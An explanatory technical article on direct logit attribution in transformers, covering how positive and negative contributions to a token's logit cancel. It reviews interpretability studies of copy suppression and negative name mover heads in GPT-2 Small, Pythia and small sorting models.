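# Direct logit attribution and the cancellation of positive and negative contributions to an output token

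## How one token's logit is written as a sum of signed contributions

Direct logit attribution breaks down the output of a transformer language model, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most text generators since. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next word. Because of how transformers are built, each logit is a sum with one term for every internal part of the network. Positive terms raise the logit and negative terms lower it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, use these terms as a first indication of which parts of the network produced a prediction.

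Positive and negative terms can both be large and still add up to a small total. A negative term might come from a part of the network that suppresses a wrong answer, corrects an excess that another part introduced, or clears away information that later parts no longer use. Sometimes it reflects only how the analyst set up the arithmetic. To choose between these explanations, we need to know exactly how the sum is derived and which of its features would change if the logit were split into terms in a different but equally valid way.

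### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries. The model looks up each token of the prompt in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector (a list of numbers) per token, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. From then on the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 coordinates.

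The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block reads the residual stream, computes something from it, and adds the result to the stream. Since blocks can only add to the stream, removing something from it means adding its negative.

An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes positive weights, summing to one, over the current and earlier positions. It "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head computes a vector from each of these positions, takes the weighted average, and multiplies it by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. A feed-forward block handles one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons.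 Each neuron computes a single number from the stream with a non-linear function, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the product to the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, usually with LayerNorm. This subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and adds a learned bias. The unembedding then turns the normalised vector into logits. Each token has an unembedding direction, and its logit is the dot product of that direction with the normalised vector (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The logit is positive when the vector points along the direction and negative when it points away from it.

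A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With z_t for the logit of token t, the probability is

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore changes nothing, because the extra factor appears above and below the line. It also follows that the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, give an example from GPT-2 Small, the smallest model of that family. After "A report about the Impressionists" the model gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The logit difference is 3.1, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22.

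### The derivation

Take the position from which the model predicts the next token, and let x be the residual stream there after the last layer. Because every block only ever adds, x is the sum of everything that any component has added at that position:

x = Σ_c w_c

Here w_c is the writing vector of component c. The components might be the embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward block. Each head has a well-defined term of its own, even though the usual implementation stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that cutting this matrix into one slice per head gives exactly the same total.

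The final normalisation and the unembedding turn x into a logit:

z_t = U_t · [ γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / ρ + β ] + b_t

U_t is the unembedding direction of token t, γ and β are the gain and bias of the normalisation, and b_t is a bias on the logit in models that have one. The symbol ⊙ denotes coordinate-wise multiplication. ρ is the standard deviation of the coordinates of x, with a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

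Almost everything in this expression is linear. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so subtracting the mean from x amounts to subtracting from each w_c its own mean. Let w_c from here on stand for the vector after that subtraction. The gain can move from one side of the dot product to the other. What remains is

z_t = Σ_c w_c · (γ ⊙ U_t) / ρ + (β · U_t + b_t)

and the direct contribution of component c to the logit of token t is the single term w_c · (γ ⊙ U_t) / ρ.

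Only the division by ρ is not linear, since ρ depends on all the components together. Direct logit attribution takes the value of ρ from the full run of the model and treats it as a constant, so the terms add up to the model's actual logit, apart from rounding. If a component had written something else, ρ would also have been different, so the formula does not give the logit that the model would then have produced. Elhage and colleagues describe this scaling as a variable reweighting of all the terms that pass through the same normalisation. It is positive and the same for all of them, so within one prompt it cannot change the sign of a contribution or the ratio between two contributions. It does vary across prompts, which matters when averaging contributions over a dataset.

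The embedding is one term in the sum. In a model with no layers it would be the only term, and Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best reproduce the statistics of which token tends to follow which. Deeper models keep this term, and it seems to help with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's embedding tends to point along that token's own unembedding direction, and the embedding term tends to raise the logit of the token the model has just read. The other terms have to outweigh this effect whenever a different token should follow, so some opposition between terms is built into the architecture.

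Biases come in two kinds. The first are fixed vectors that the attention and feed-forward blocks add to the stream, which an analyst can list as separate components or count with the block that adds them. The biases inside the attention heads also reduce to constants of this kind, because the attention weights sum to one. The second kind, β · U_t + b_t, is not divided by ρ and raises or lowers token t's logit by the same amount on every prompt. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a software library for analysing transformers, does much of this rearrangement once, in the weights themselves. It merges the learned parameters of each normalisation into the matrix that follows, centres the weights that write to the stream, and combines the attention biases into one output bias per block.

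The terms can be divided further. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over neurons, so each neuron has a direct contribution too. Ferrando and colleagues found one neuron that raised the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", for instance "movie" relative to "movies" after "William described this". A head's output can likewise be divided by source position, provided the analyst takes the attention weights from the run as given. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a logit is the sum of 97 terms if the units are blocks plus the embedding (leaving biases aside), and of more than 300,000 if the feed-forward blocks are split into neurons.

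### From the logit lens to single components

The idea grew out of the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as though that layer were the last. This "logit lens" gave surprisingly readable results. In early layers the top-ranked token was often nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, and from the middle of the network onward it moved towards the final prediction. On a prompt whose second half repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", "plasma" became the top-ranked token only in the very last layers, although the word appears earlier in the text.

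The logit lens shows approximate running totals of the sum in the formula. They are approximate because the lens normalises each intermediate vector by that vector's own scale, and nostalgebraist's plots also left out the learned gain. If the running total falls between two layers, the net contribution to the token's logit there was negative. The totals don't show whether one head caused the fall or whether several large terms of both signs nearly cancelled within the layer.

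Elhage and colleagues discuss the logit lens, but argue that because the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of many heads and neurons, it is natural to multiply each output through to the logits separately. They work this out for toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, leaving biases out of the main derivation and covering normalisation in an appendix. For an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, they show the head's effect on the logit of the next token at every position of a text. This effect is the head's direct contribution, calculated without normalisation.

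Two years later Ferrando and colleagues applied the sum to complete models, including GPT-2 versions of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They focused on comparing a target token with a "foil", an approach taken from earlier work by Yin and Neubig. They wanted to trace logits back to the words of the prompt, and they checked whether the method singled out the word that settles the grammar, such as "report" in the sentence about the Impressionists. In GPT-2 Small, one of their two logit-based scores agreed best with the grammatical evidence on seven of nine sets of test sentences, and a gradient-based score did better on the other two. These tests measure whether the scores match a linguist's expectation, not whether they match what the network does internally. Ferrando and colleagues made no interventions on the network, and they recommend the method as a debugging tool for use alongside others.

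### A worked example

Suppose a model has five components, listed here in order of depth, which make the following contributions to the logits of a target token and a rival token. The numbers are invented.

| Component | Target | Rival | Target minus rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +5 | +1 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| 5 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Net | 2 | 0 | 2 |
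| Opposing mass | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The net is the sum of the signed contributions. The opposing mass is the total size of the contributions that lower the quantity being measured. The target's column looks dramatic on its own because the earlier components add 10 units of support for the target and the last two remove 8. A logit lens with a fixed scale would show the target's score rising from 6 to 9 to 10, then falling to 5 and then 2.

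The rival's column follows almost the same pattern. Component 5 lowers both logits by 3, so it doesn't affect which token ranks higher. Component 4 lowers the target's logit by 5 and the rival's by 4, so it reduces the target's lead by only 1. The negative contributions, which total 8 for the target's logit, total only 1 in the last column. The target's lead over the rival runs 1, 3, 3, 2, 2 through the network and doesn't collapse at the end. Component 2 adds the most to this lead, although component 1 adds the most to the target's logit.

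Most of the cancellation in the target token's logit therefore disappears when we ask why the model prefers that token to the first rival. People usually care about this kind of comparison, since only differences between logits affect the probabilities, but the result depends on the rival chosen. Take another token with contributions +2, +1, 0, −4 and 0, for a logit of −1. The differences from the target are now +4, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The opposing mass is back up to 4, and component 5, which was irrelevant in the first comparison, now makes the largest negative contribution. When the rival is the strongest competitor, as the first one is here, the logit difference is called the margin.

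### Why a single logit needs a reference

A deeper reason to distrust the target's column is that the direct contributions can change while the model's output probabilities stay the same. If we subtract any vector v from every token's unembedding direction, all the logits on any given prompt fall by the same amount, so the probabilities after softmax don't change. But component c's direct contribution to each token falls by w_c · (γ ⊙ v) / ρ, which differs from component to component.

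If no component's writing vector on the prompt is a linear combination of the others, v can be chosen to produce any pattern of shifts, however large. One choice adds 10 to everything component 1 contributes and subtracts 10 from everything component 2 contributes. The target's column becomes +16, −7, +1, −5, −3. Its logit is still 2 and all probabilities are unchanged, but the opposing mass has risen from 8 to 15, and component 2 has gone from supporting the target to being its strongest opponent. Because an analyst can nearly double the amount of cancellation without changing the model's behaviour, that amount alone cannot be a fact about the behaviour.

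One remedy is to centre the logits by subtracting the average unembedding direction from every token's unembedding direction. This cancels any v added or removed beforehand, because v changes the average as much as it changes each direction. TransformerLens offers centring as a standard step, on the grounds that softmax is unaffected when every logit shifts by the same amount. If the example's vocabulary consisted of only the target and the first rival, centring would leave the target with contributions of +0.5, +1, 0, −0.5 and 0, and the rival with the same values but opposite signs. In a real model the average runs over tens of thousands of tokens, so a centred contribution measures support for the target relative to an average token. That average is a definite reference but hardly a natural one, since rare fragments of foreign words count towards it as much as "the" does.

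The other remedy is to compare tokens in pairs. The vector v cancels in the difference U_target − U_rival, so the last column of the table is the same for every choice of v. Pairing is essentially the same operation as centring, since choosing the rival's direction as v gives the logit difference. Pairing works better when the prompt suggests an obvious alternative, such as "has" against "have", and centring is useful otherwise.

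### Coarser units, less opposition

If components 1 and 4 of the same five-part model are treated as one unit, perhaps because they always act together, the target's contributions become +1 for the merged unit, +3, +1 and −3. The net is still 2, but the opposing mass falls from 8 to 3. In the column of differences, the merged unit contributes +1 − 1 = 0, and no negative contributions remain.

In general, merging terms never raises the opposing mass, and splitting them never lowers it. If a group's positive terms total P and its negative terms total N in magnitude, the merged unit adds either nothing or N − P to the opposing mass, and neither can exceed N. A count by neuron will therefore show at least as much cancellation as a count by feed-forward block on the same model and prompt. Any measured amount of cancellation in a real model needs to be reported with its unit and reference token.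 Averaging over prompts has an effect similar to merging. A head that contributes +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half has an average of zero and appears to contribute nothing.

No unit for dividing the sum is mathematically more correct than another. Heads and neurons have the advantage of being defined by the architecture, so two researchers will draw the boundaries in the same place. Whether those boundaries match the model's functional parts can't be determined from the sum and has to be tested empirically.

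### What the sum leaves open

The table doesn't show which positive contribution a negative one offsets. In the target's column, component 1 contributes +6 and component 4 contributes −5. Their sizes and order are consistent with component 4 cancelling component 1, but don't establish it. The positive contributions sum to +10 and the negative ones to −8, and the total is the same however they are paired.

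The sum of contributions cannot show whether one component is responding to another. Consider two imaginary networks that both have the contributions in the table above on this prompt. In network A, component 4 writes −5 in response to what component 1 has written, and would write nothing without it. In network B, component 4 writes −5 in response to a word in the prompt, whatever component 1 does. Silencing component 1 in network A removes both the +6 and the −5, so the target's logit goes from 2 to 1. In network B it removes only the +6, so the logit falls to −4. Behavior like network A's also occurs in practice. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* identifies heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote, and argues that direct logit attribution can mislead for that reason.

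### Direct effects, total effects and interventions

The gap between the two networks has a compact expression, for which Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, gives a short derivation. Let a be the output of one head, R(a) the sum of everything that later parts of the network add after reading a, and W_U the matrix of unembedding directions. Leaving out the normalisation, and anything already in the stream beforehand,

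logits = W_U (a + R(a)) = W_U a + W_U R(a)

The first term reaches the output directly, and the second reaches it through later components. Direct logit attribution computes the first term and attributes each piece of the second to the later component that wrote it, even when that component was only responding to a.

The effect of a vector a is measured by replacing it with another vector a′. The direct effect is the change in the output when a′ replaces a only on the path directly to the final normalisation and the unembedding, while all later components still receive a. The total effect is the change in the output when the rest of the model runs again with a′, so that every later component can respond. Ignoring the change of scale, setting component 1 to zero has a direct effect of −6 on the target's logit in both networks. The total effect is −1 in network A and −6 in network B.

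The direct effect and the direct contribution are related but not identical. If a′ is zero and ρ is held fixed, the direct effect is the contribution with its sign reversed. In an actual rerun, however, the final normalisation computes a new ρ. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that this makes the two quantities differ across heads in GPT-2 Small, but not in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

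Ablation means replacing a component's output and rerunning the model, and it comes in three kinds. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt, usually chosen at random. The results can differ considerably. Suppose component 4 writes −5 to the target on this prompt, −4 on average and −2 on a particular other prompt, and no later component responds to it. Zero ablation then raises the target's logit from 2 to 7, mean ablation raises it to 3, and resampling from that other prompt raises it to 5. Most of what component 4 writes is the same from prompt to prompt, like a bias, and only mean ablation isolates the part specific to this prompt.

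A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers met in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. An average of many outputs can have the same problem. Resampling supplies a vector that the component actually produces, but it brings in information about another text, and the result needs averaging over many draws. The methods can also be combined. Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention weights of their two-layer model, forced the model to reuse them, and replaced the heads' outputs first with zeros and then with the outputs saved from the previous run. They used the differences in prediction error to measure how much the model gained from paths through one head and how much from paths through two.

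Activation patching also uses a second prompt, but the experimenter chooses it to differ from the first in only one respect. For the sentence about the Impressionists, the second prompt could begin with "Two reports" instead of "One report", which changes the correct verb from "has" to "have". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the second. If the logit difference between "has" and "have" drops, that activation carries information about whether the subject is singular, and the model uses it. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. A component that responds to the topic of painting would behave the same way on both prompts, so patching it would change nothing, however large its direct contribution to "has".

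The sum is still useful because it can be recomputed after an intervention. Measuring component 4's contribution after removing component 1 distinguishes the two networks, because it drops from −5 to zero in A and stays at −5 in B. The drop in A doesn't show whether component 1 acted on component 4 directly or through component 2 or 3. Testing that requires another run with component 1 removed and components 2 and 3 held at their original outputs.

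## Heads in GPT-2 Small that write against the name being copied

In network A of the previous section, one component cancelled most of an earlier one's contribution. Two attention heads in GPT-2 Small do something similar on a simple sentence-completion task, and few negative contributions in any language model have been studied as closely. All the components in this section are attention heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

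### The indirect-object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. They built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 English first names, varying which of the two names came first. They then measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 prompts this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

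They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, a part of the network that can still do the task when everything outside it outputs only an average. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the last position, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, place on average 0.59 of their attention on the correct name and copy it into the last position, which raises its logit.

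The S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where later heads attend. Despite their name, they are not suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token they attend to. Most of their influence appears in direct logit attribution as a positive contribution from the name movers.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that act on the output. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, only along the paths from that head to the logits. All other heads kept their original outputs. The feed-forward blocks in between could respond to the change, so this method measures slightly more than the direct effect defined earlier. The logit difference fell sharply when they patched any of the three name movers, and rose sharply when they patched L10H7 or L11H10, so these two heads work against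 the correct answer in the unaltered model.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads write. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward block, computed what a head would write if it attended only to that position, and converted the result to logits. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For L10H7 and L11H10, they flipped the sign of the output first, and the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. These two heads attend to names as the name movers do but write roughly the reverse, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers.

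Removing these heads from the circuit gives an idea of how large their effect is. The circuit's logit difference was 3.27 without L10H7, 3.13 without L11H10, and 4.07 with both removed. The second removal therefore adds 0.80 or 0.94, depending on the order. The effect of the first removal is less certain, because the appendix with these figures gives 2.62 for the intact circuit, while the main text gives 87% of the full model's 3.56, or about 3.1. If the higher value is right, removing only one of the heads changes the logit difference very little, and an analyst who ablated heads one at a time could easily have missed both.

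The negative heads also complicate the usual test of a circuit, whether it reproduces the full model's score. A smaller circuit without the negative heads, and without a group of backup heads that take over only when the name movers fail, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. A circuit can match the full model's score without working the same way if the positive and negative contributions it omits cancel. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the small circuit and from the full model, their scores differed widely.

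### Copy suppression, step by step

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads might help the model "hedge" and so avoid a high loss when it is wrong. They also found that, on random token sequences that repeat after 100 tokens, the same heads lowered the logit of the token that would continue the repetition, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on names.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that, more generally, the head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers are about to copy from the context. Their standard example is "All's fair in love and", where simple copying would produce "love" as the next word.

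1. Earlier layers favour a token that already occurs in the text. At the position of "and", the logit lens shows "love" among the likely next words before layer 10.
2. L10H7 responds to that prediction in the residual stream by attending back to the earlier "love".
3. Its output weights turn the representation of "love" into a vector that points against the unembedding direction of "love". The logit of "love" falls, and "war" gains probability.

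On the name task, L9H6 and L9H9 first copy "Mary" into the last position. L10H7 then attends to "Mary" and removes part of what they added, though not enough to change the model's top prediction. As in network A, ablating the name movers makes the negative heads write less against the name.

McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of completions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for about half of its benefit to the model. They counted a sampled completion as copy suppression if a token from the context was among the ten most probable predictions at the head's input, one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. About 80% of the sample qualified. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the head lowered the logit of "Adobe", when the correct next word was "passwords".

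### What the weights show

Examples can be selective, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the second and third steps on the head's weights, without running text through the model. For the third step they imagined that the head attends to a single position that carries information about one token only. A product of weight matrices then gives the head's effect on every logit:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

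W_E is the embedding matrix, and MLP₀ is the first feed-forward block, whose output serves as the token's effective representation. W_OV is the matrix that converts what the head attends to into what it writes, and W_U holds the unembedding directions. Combining these gives a table with one column per attended token and one row per output token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entry where row and column are the same token should be among the most negative in its column. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that entry was among the ten most negative out of about 50,000. On real text, when the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, the share was 78.24%.

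Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". They fit the account fairly well, because one "the" in a text gives little reason to expect another, so there is little naive copying to suppress. The head also suppresses related forms of a word. After "prisons" it may lower the logit for "prison" the most, and after "Wrap" it may lower the logit for "wrapping".

For the second step, McDougall and colleagues tested which token the head would attend to if the residual stream contained only the unembedding direction of one token, as though the model were confidently predicting that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the strongest match was the token itself. A head that looks for identical tokens might pass the same test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. To check for this, they replaced the predicted token's unembedding direction with its effective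 representation as an input, and the match was much weaker. L10H7 therefore responds to the model's prediction and not merely to the current input token.

This second step holds only partly on real prompts. On the name task, McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into a part parallel to the unembedding direction of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part had slightly more influence than the parallel part on how strongly L10H7 attended to "Mary". It makes no direct contribution to the logit of "Mary", so a table of those contributions doesn't show it, and its content is unknown. A large direct contribution from the name movers does occur together with a large negative one from L10H7, but the first is only part of what triggers the second.

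### How much of the head does this explain?

McDougall and colleagues next removed everything from L10H7 except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They kept only the component of the head's output from each attended position that lay along the attended token's unembedding direction, and only when that component was negative. They also replaced the vectors from all but 5% of source tokens with averages, keeping those that the logit lens ranked as the most probable next tokens.

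They compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another that is zero when they match. The baseline was the divergence caused by mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect. With a bar for the average over web text,

share explained = 1 − D̄(only copy suppression kept) / D̄(head's direct effect removed)

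With both the output and attention restricted, the share was 76.9%. Restricting only the output left 81.1%, and restricting only attention left 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where ablating the head did the most damage, the share was 88.1%.

The 76.9% is a proportion of an average distance between distributions, so it doesn't mean that the head performs copy suppression 76.9% of the time. McDougall and colleagues obtained 82% when they measured the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when they counted the size of each change in loss regardless of its direction. The test is also somewhat lenient. L10H7 scored highest among the heads in the last three layers, but many of the others scored above 50%, and not all of those are considered suppression heads.

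In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction, and left the output side alone. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% when they included the directions of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. The claim about what L10H7 writes is therefore better supported than the claim about what makes it attend. In many of the failures, the head had attended to a capitalised word that the simplified rule overlooked.

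### The sign depends on the target

If a head lowers the logit of token T by an amount s and leaves the others alone, its contribution to the difference between the right answer and a rival is

- −s when T is the right answer
- +s when T is the rival
- 0 when T is neither.

L10H7 computes the same thing in all three cases. On the name task it suppresses "Mary", the correct answer, so it appears to oppose the answer, while in the sentence about Adobe it suppresses a wrong word and appears to support the answer. Over web text as a whole, the head lowers the model's loss, but McDougall and colleagues found that it harms almost as many completions as it helps. "Negative name mover" describes L10H7 well on one set of prompts, all chosen so that the copied name is the right one.

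In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts containing false statements, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. The copied word received the higher probability in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Ortu and colleagues found that the most active heads attend to the position of "Google", whichever answer they make more likely. The heads that make "Apple" more likely lower the logit of "Google" and do little to raise the logit of "Apple" directly.

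That last finding concerns single logits, so it depends on the reference used for them. Raising "Apple" by 2 and lowering "Google" by 2 have the same effect on the logit difference. An intervention on attention provides more evidence. Ortu and colleagues multiplied a few attention weights from the last position to the position of "Google" and reported that this substantially strengthened the factual answer. Multiplying one weight by five makes the contribution from that position five times as large. If that contribution lowers "Google", increasing it favors "Apple" over "Google".

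Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They report that Ortu and colleagues modified the same two heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, by a factor of five. These heads oppose the correct answer in the name task but promote the factual answer here. Copy suppression predicts both results, since in each case the heads lower the logit of a token that the model is about to copy. One sentence in the reproduction describes the selected heads as those that most increase the counterfactual answer. That can't be right if amplifying them strengthens the factual answer, and it conflicts with the other evidence about these two heads.

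The match covers which heads are involved, the position they attend to and the direction of their effect. It would be stronger with a test of the first step, which would involve removing the earlier heads that copy "Google" and checking whether L10H7 still attends to it.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the criterion Ortu and colleagues had intended, which was that the model gives the true answer when nothing contradicts it. The main findings held on properly filtered data, in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. The intervention on L10H7 and L11H10 did not work for subjects that are rare in the original dataset, more than half of which concerns vehicles and computers. Some prompts also contain the true answer in the name of the thing they ask about, so the model could copy either answer and the prompt no longer clearly tests copying against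 recall. Heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and more recent model.

### Why would training produce a head that lowers the right answer?

McDougall and colleagues tentatively suggest three reasons for copy suppression. The heads might correct overconfidence, counteract naive copying by earlier layers, or offset a tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The third reason can't be the whole explanation, because the team also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Those models were also trained without dropout, the random disabling of units during training, so copy suppression doesn't need dropout either.

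The overconfidence hypothesis is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose earlier layers copy a name that turns out to be right 70% of the time but give it a probability of 95%, with the other 5% on a single alternative. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, so on average it is

−0.7 ln 0.95 − 0.3 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.93

If a later head lowers the name's logit by about 2.1, the name's probability falls to 70% and the average loss falls to 0.61. The head adds about 0.31 to the loss when the name is right and removes about 1.79 when it is wrong. An analyst who tested this head only on prompts where the name is right would see only the increase in loss. The name task contains only such prompts, so it cannot be used to determine whether L10H7 helps the model overall.

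Some direct evidence supports the hypothesis. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head's direct contribution changes the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Most heads reduce entropy, while L10H7 and L11H10 increase it. L10H7 also stood out for lowering a measure of overconfidence that most heads raise. However, their text also says that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which is the opposite of what the rest of the result implies. They also point out that better calibration could be a side effect of suppressing copies, since models are often too confident about copied tokens.

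### A suppressing head that adds confidence

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) got a different result with a much smaller model. They trained a transformer with one layer, two heads and no feed-forward blocks to sort lists of ten numbers. On lists whose neighbouring values were close together, about 2.2 apart on average, one head learned to copy numbers from the unsorted list, while the other learned to attend to much the same numbers and lower their logits.

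Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left the model's sorting accuracy unchanged, but slightly raised its loss and made its predictions less certain. The suppressing head had therefore been making the model a little more confident. A head that subtracts can do this if it lowers the scores of the wrong numbers more than the score of the right one. Suppose the copying head gives the right number a score of 8 and a rival 5. If the suppressing head takes 1 from the right number and 3 from the rival, the right number's lead grows from 3 to 5.

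Urdshals and Urdshals propose that such heads calibrate copying, reducing confidence where copying is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and increasing it where copying is nearly always right, as in sorting. This is reasonable, but their two ablations don't test it. A test would vary how often copying is right, for instance by adding errors to the training lists, and check whether the head's effect on confidence changes sign. They also measured only entropy, which reflects how confident a model is but not whether that confidence is justified.

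A more basic limit of the comparison with GPT-2 is that both heads of the sorting model are in the same layer and run in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output. It resembles L10H7 in what it attends to and what it writes, but it can't do the first half of copy suppression, which is responding to an earlier copy. If the copying head were removed, the suppressing head would keep subtracting as before, like component 4 in network B.

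Their account of how the head arises also has little to do with confidence. On these fairly uniform lists the model barely needs a second head, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, weakens it. The head gradually loses the range of numbers it used to copy and ends up making small corrections to the other head's output. On lists with still more uniform spacing, the second head becomes almost inactive. So a suppressing head can develop from a spare one, and calibration is at most a partial explanation for this model. The result refutes the general claim that suppressing heads exist to reduce confidence, but it bears less on L10H7, for which there is direct evidence of a confidence-reducing effect.

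### Copying comes before suppression

To further test their hypotheses, McDougall and colleagues suggested checking whether suppression appears together with copying as a model trains, using copies saved at different stages. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran a similar test in *Copying Before Suppression*, using the same name task and Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

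Early in training, all three models choose between the two names at about chance level. They then favour the repeated name for a while, and later become nearly perfect. The 160M model is at its worst after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, when it ranks the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts. Its loss on general text falls steadily through the same period. Nine other training runs at this size showed the same dip in accuracy.

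To find out why, Dahiya and Blondin used one set of prompts to pick out heads that seemed to do harm at the low point, then tested those heads on another set. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. The logit difference between the correct and repeated names rose by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models, from smallest to largest. They also changed only the first mention of the name, which these heads read, and the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. So the heads do copy names, and at this stage the copying lowers the logit difference. On a stricter test, where the correct name also had to gain on an unrelated third name, the benefit of removing the heads was clear in the two smaller models but not in the largest.

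They then traced the head that contributes most to the correct preference at the end of training back through training. In all three models, this head attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The table compares the head at the low point and at the end of training. The last column gives the low-point model's logit difference before and after they gave only that head its end-of-training weights.

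| Model | Attention to second "John" | Output along the direction of "John" | Logit difference at the low point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.03 → −6.22 | −0.75 → +0.85 |
| 410M | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.01 → −2.10 | −0.70 → +1.88 |
| 1B | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.03 → −7.27 | −0.54 → +0.98 |

At the low point, the suppressing head is almost inactive. In the 160M model, its attention to the second "John" reaches 0.849 1,000 steps later, as performance recovers. The transplanted weights close 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap between the low point and the finished model. Suppression by one head can therefore reverse the early preference on average, but other changes in training account for much of the final result.

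On this task, the Pythia heads contribute positively to the logit difference because they lower the logit of "John", while L10H7 contributes negatively because it lowers that of "Mary". It is less certain whether the mechanism is the same. Like the Pythia heads, GPT-2's S-inhibition heads attend from the last position to the second "John", and they act by redirecting other heads. The Pythia heads' large negative output along the direction of "John" suggests that they act on the logit directly, but Dahiya and Blondin selected them by total effect, part of which may pass through later heads.

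The order of events fits the hypothesis that suppression develops in response to naive copying. It fits less well with a narrow version of the overconfidence hypothesis, in which a head learns to suppress tokens to which the model already assigns a probability close to 1. At the 160M model's low point, the repeated name has an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, so neither is close to certain. However, the head may have developed in response to other training text where copied words were close to certain.

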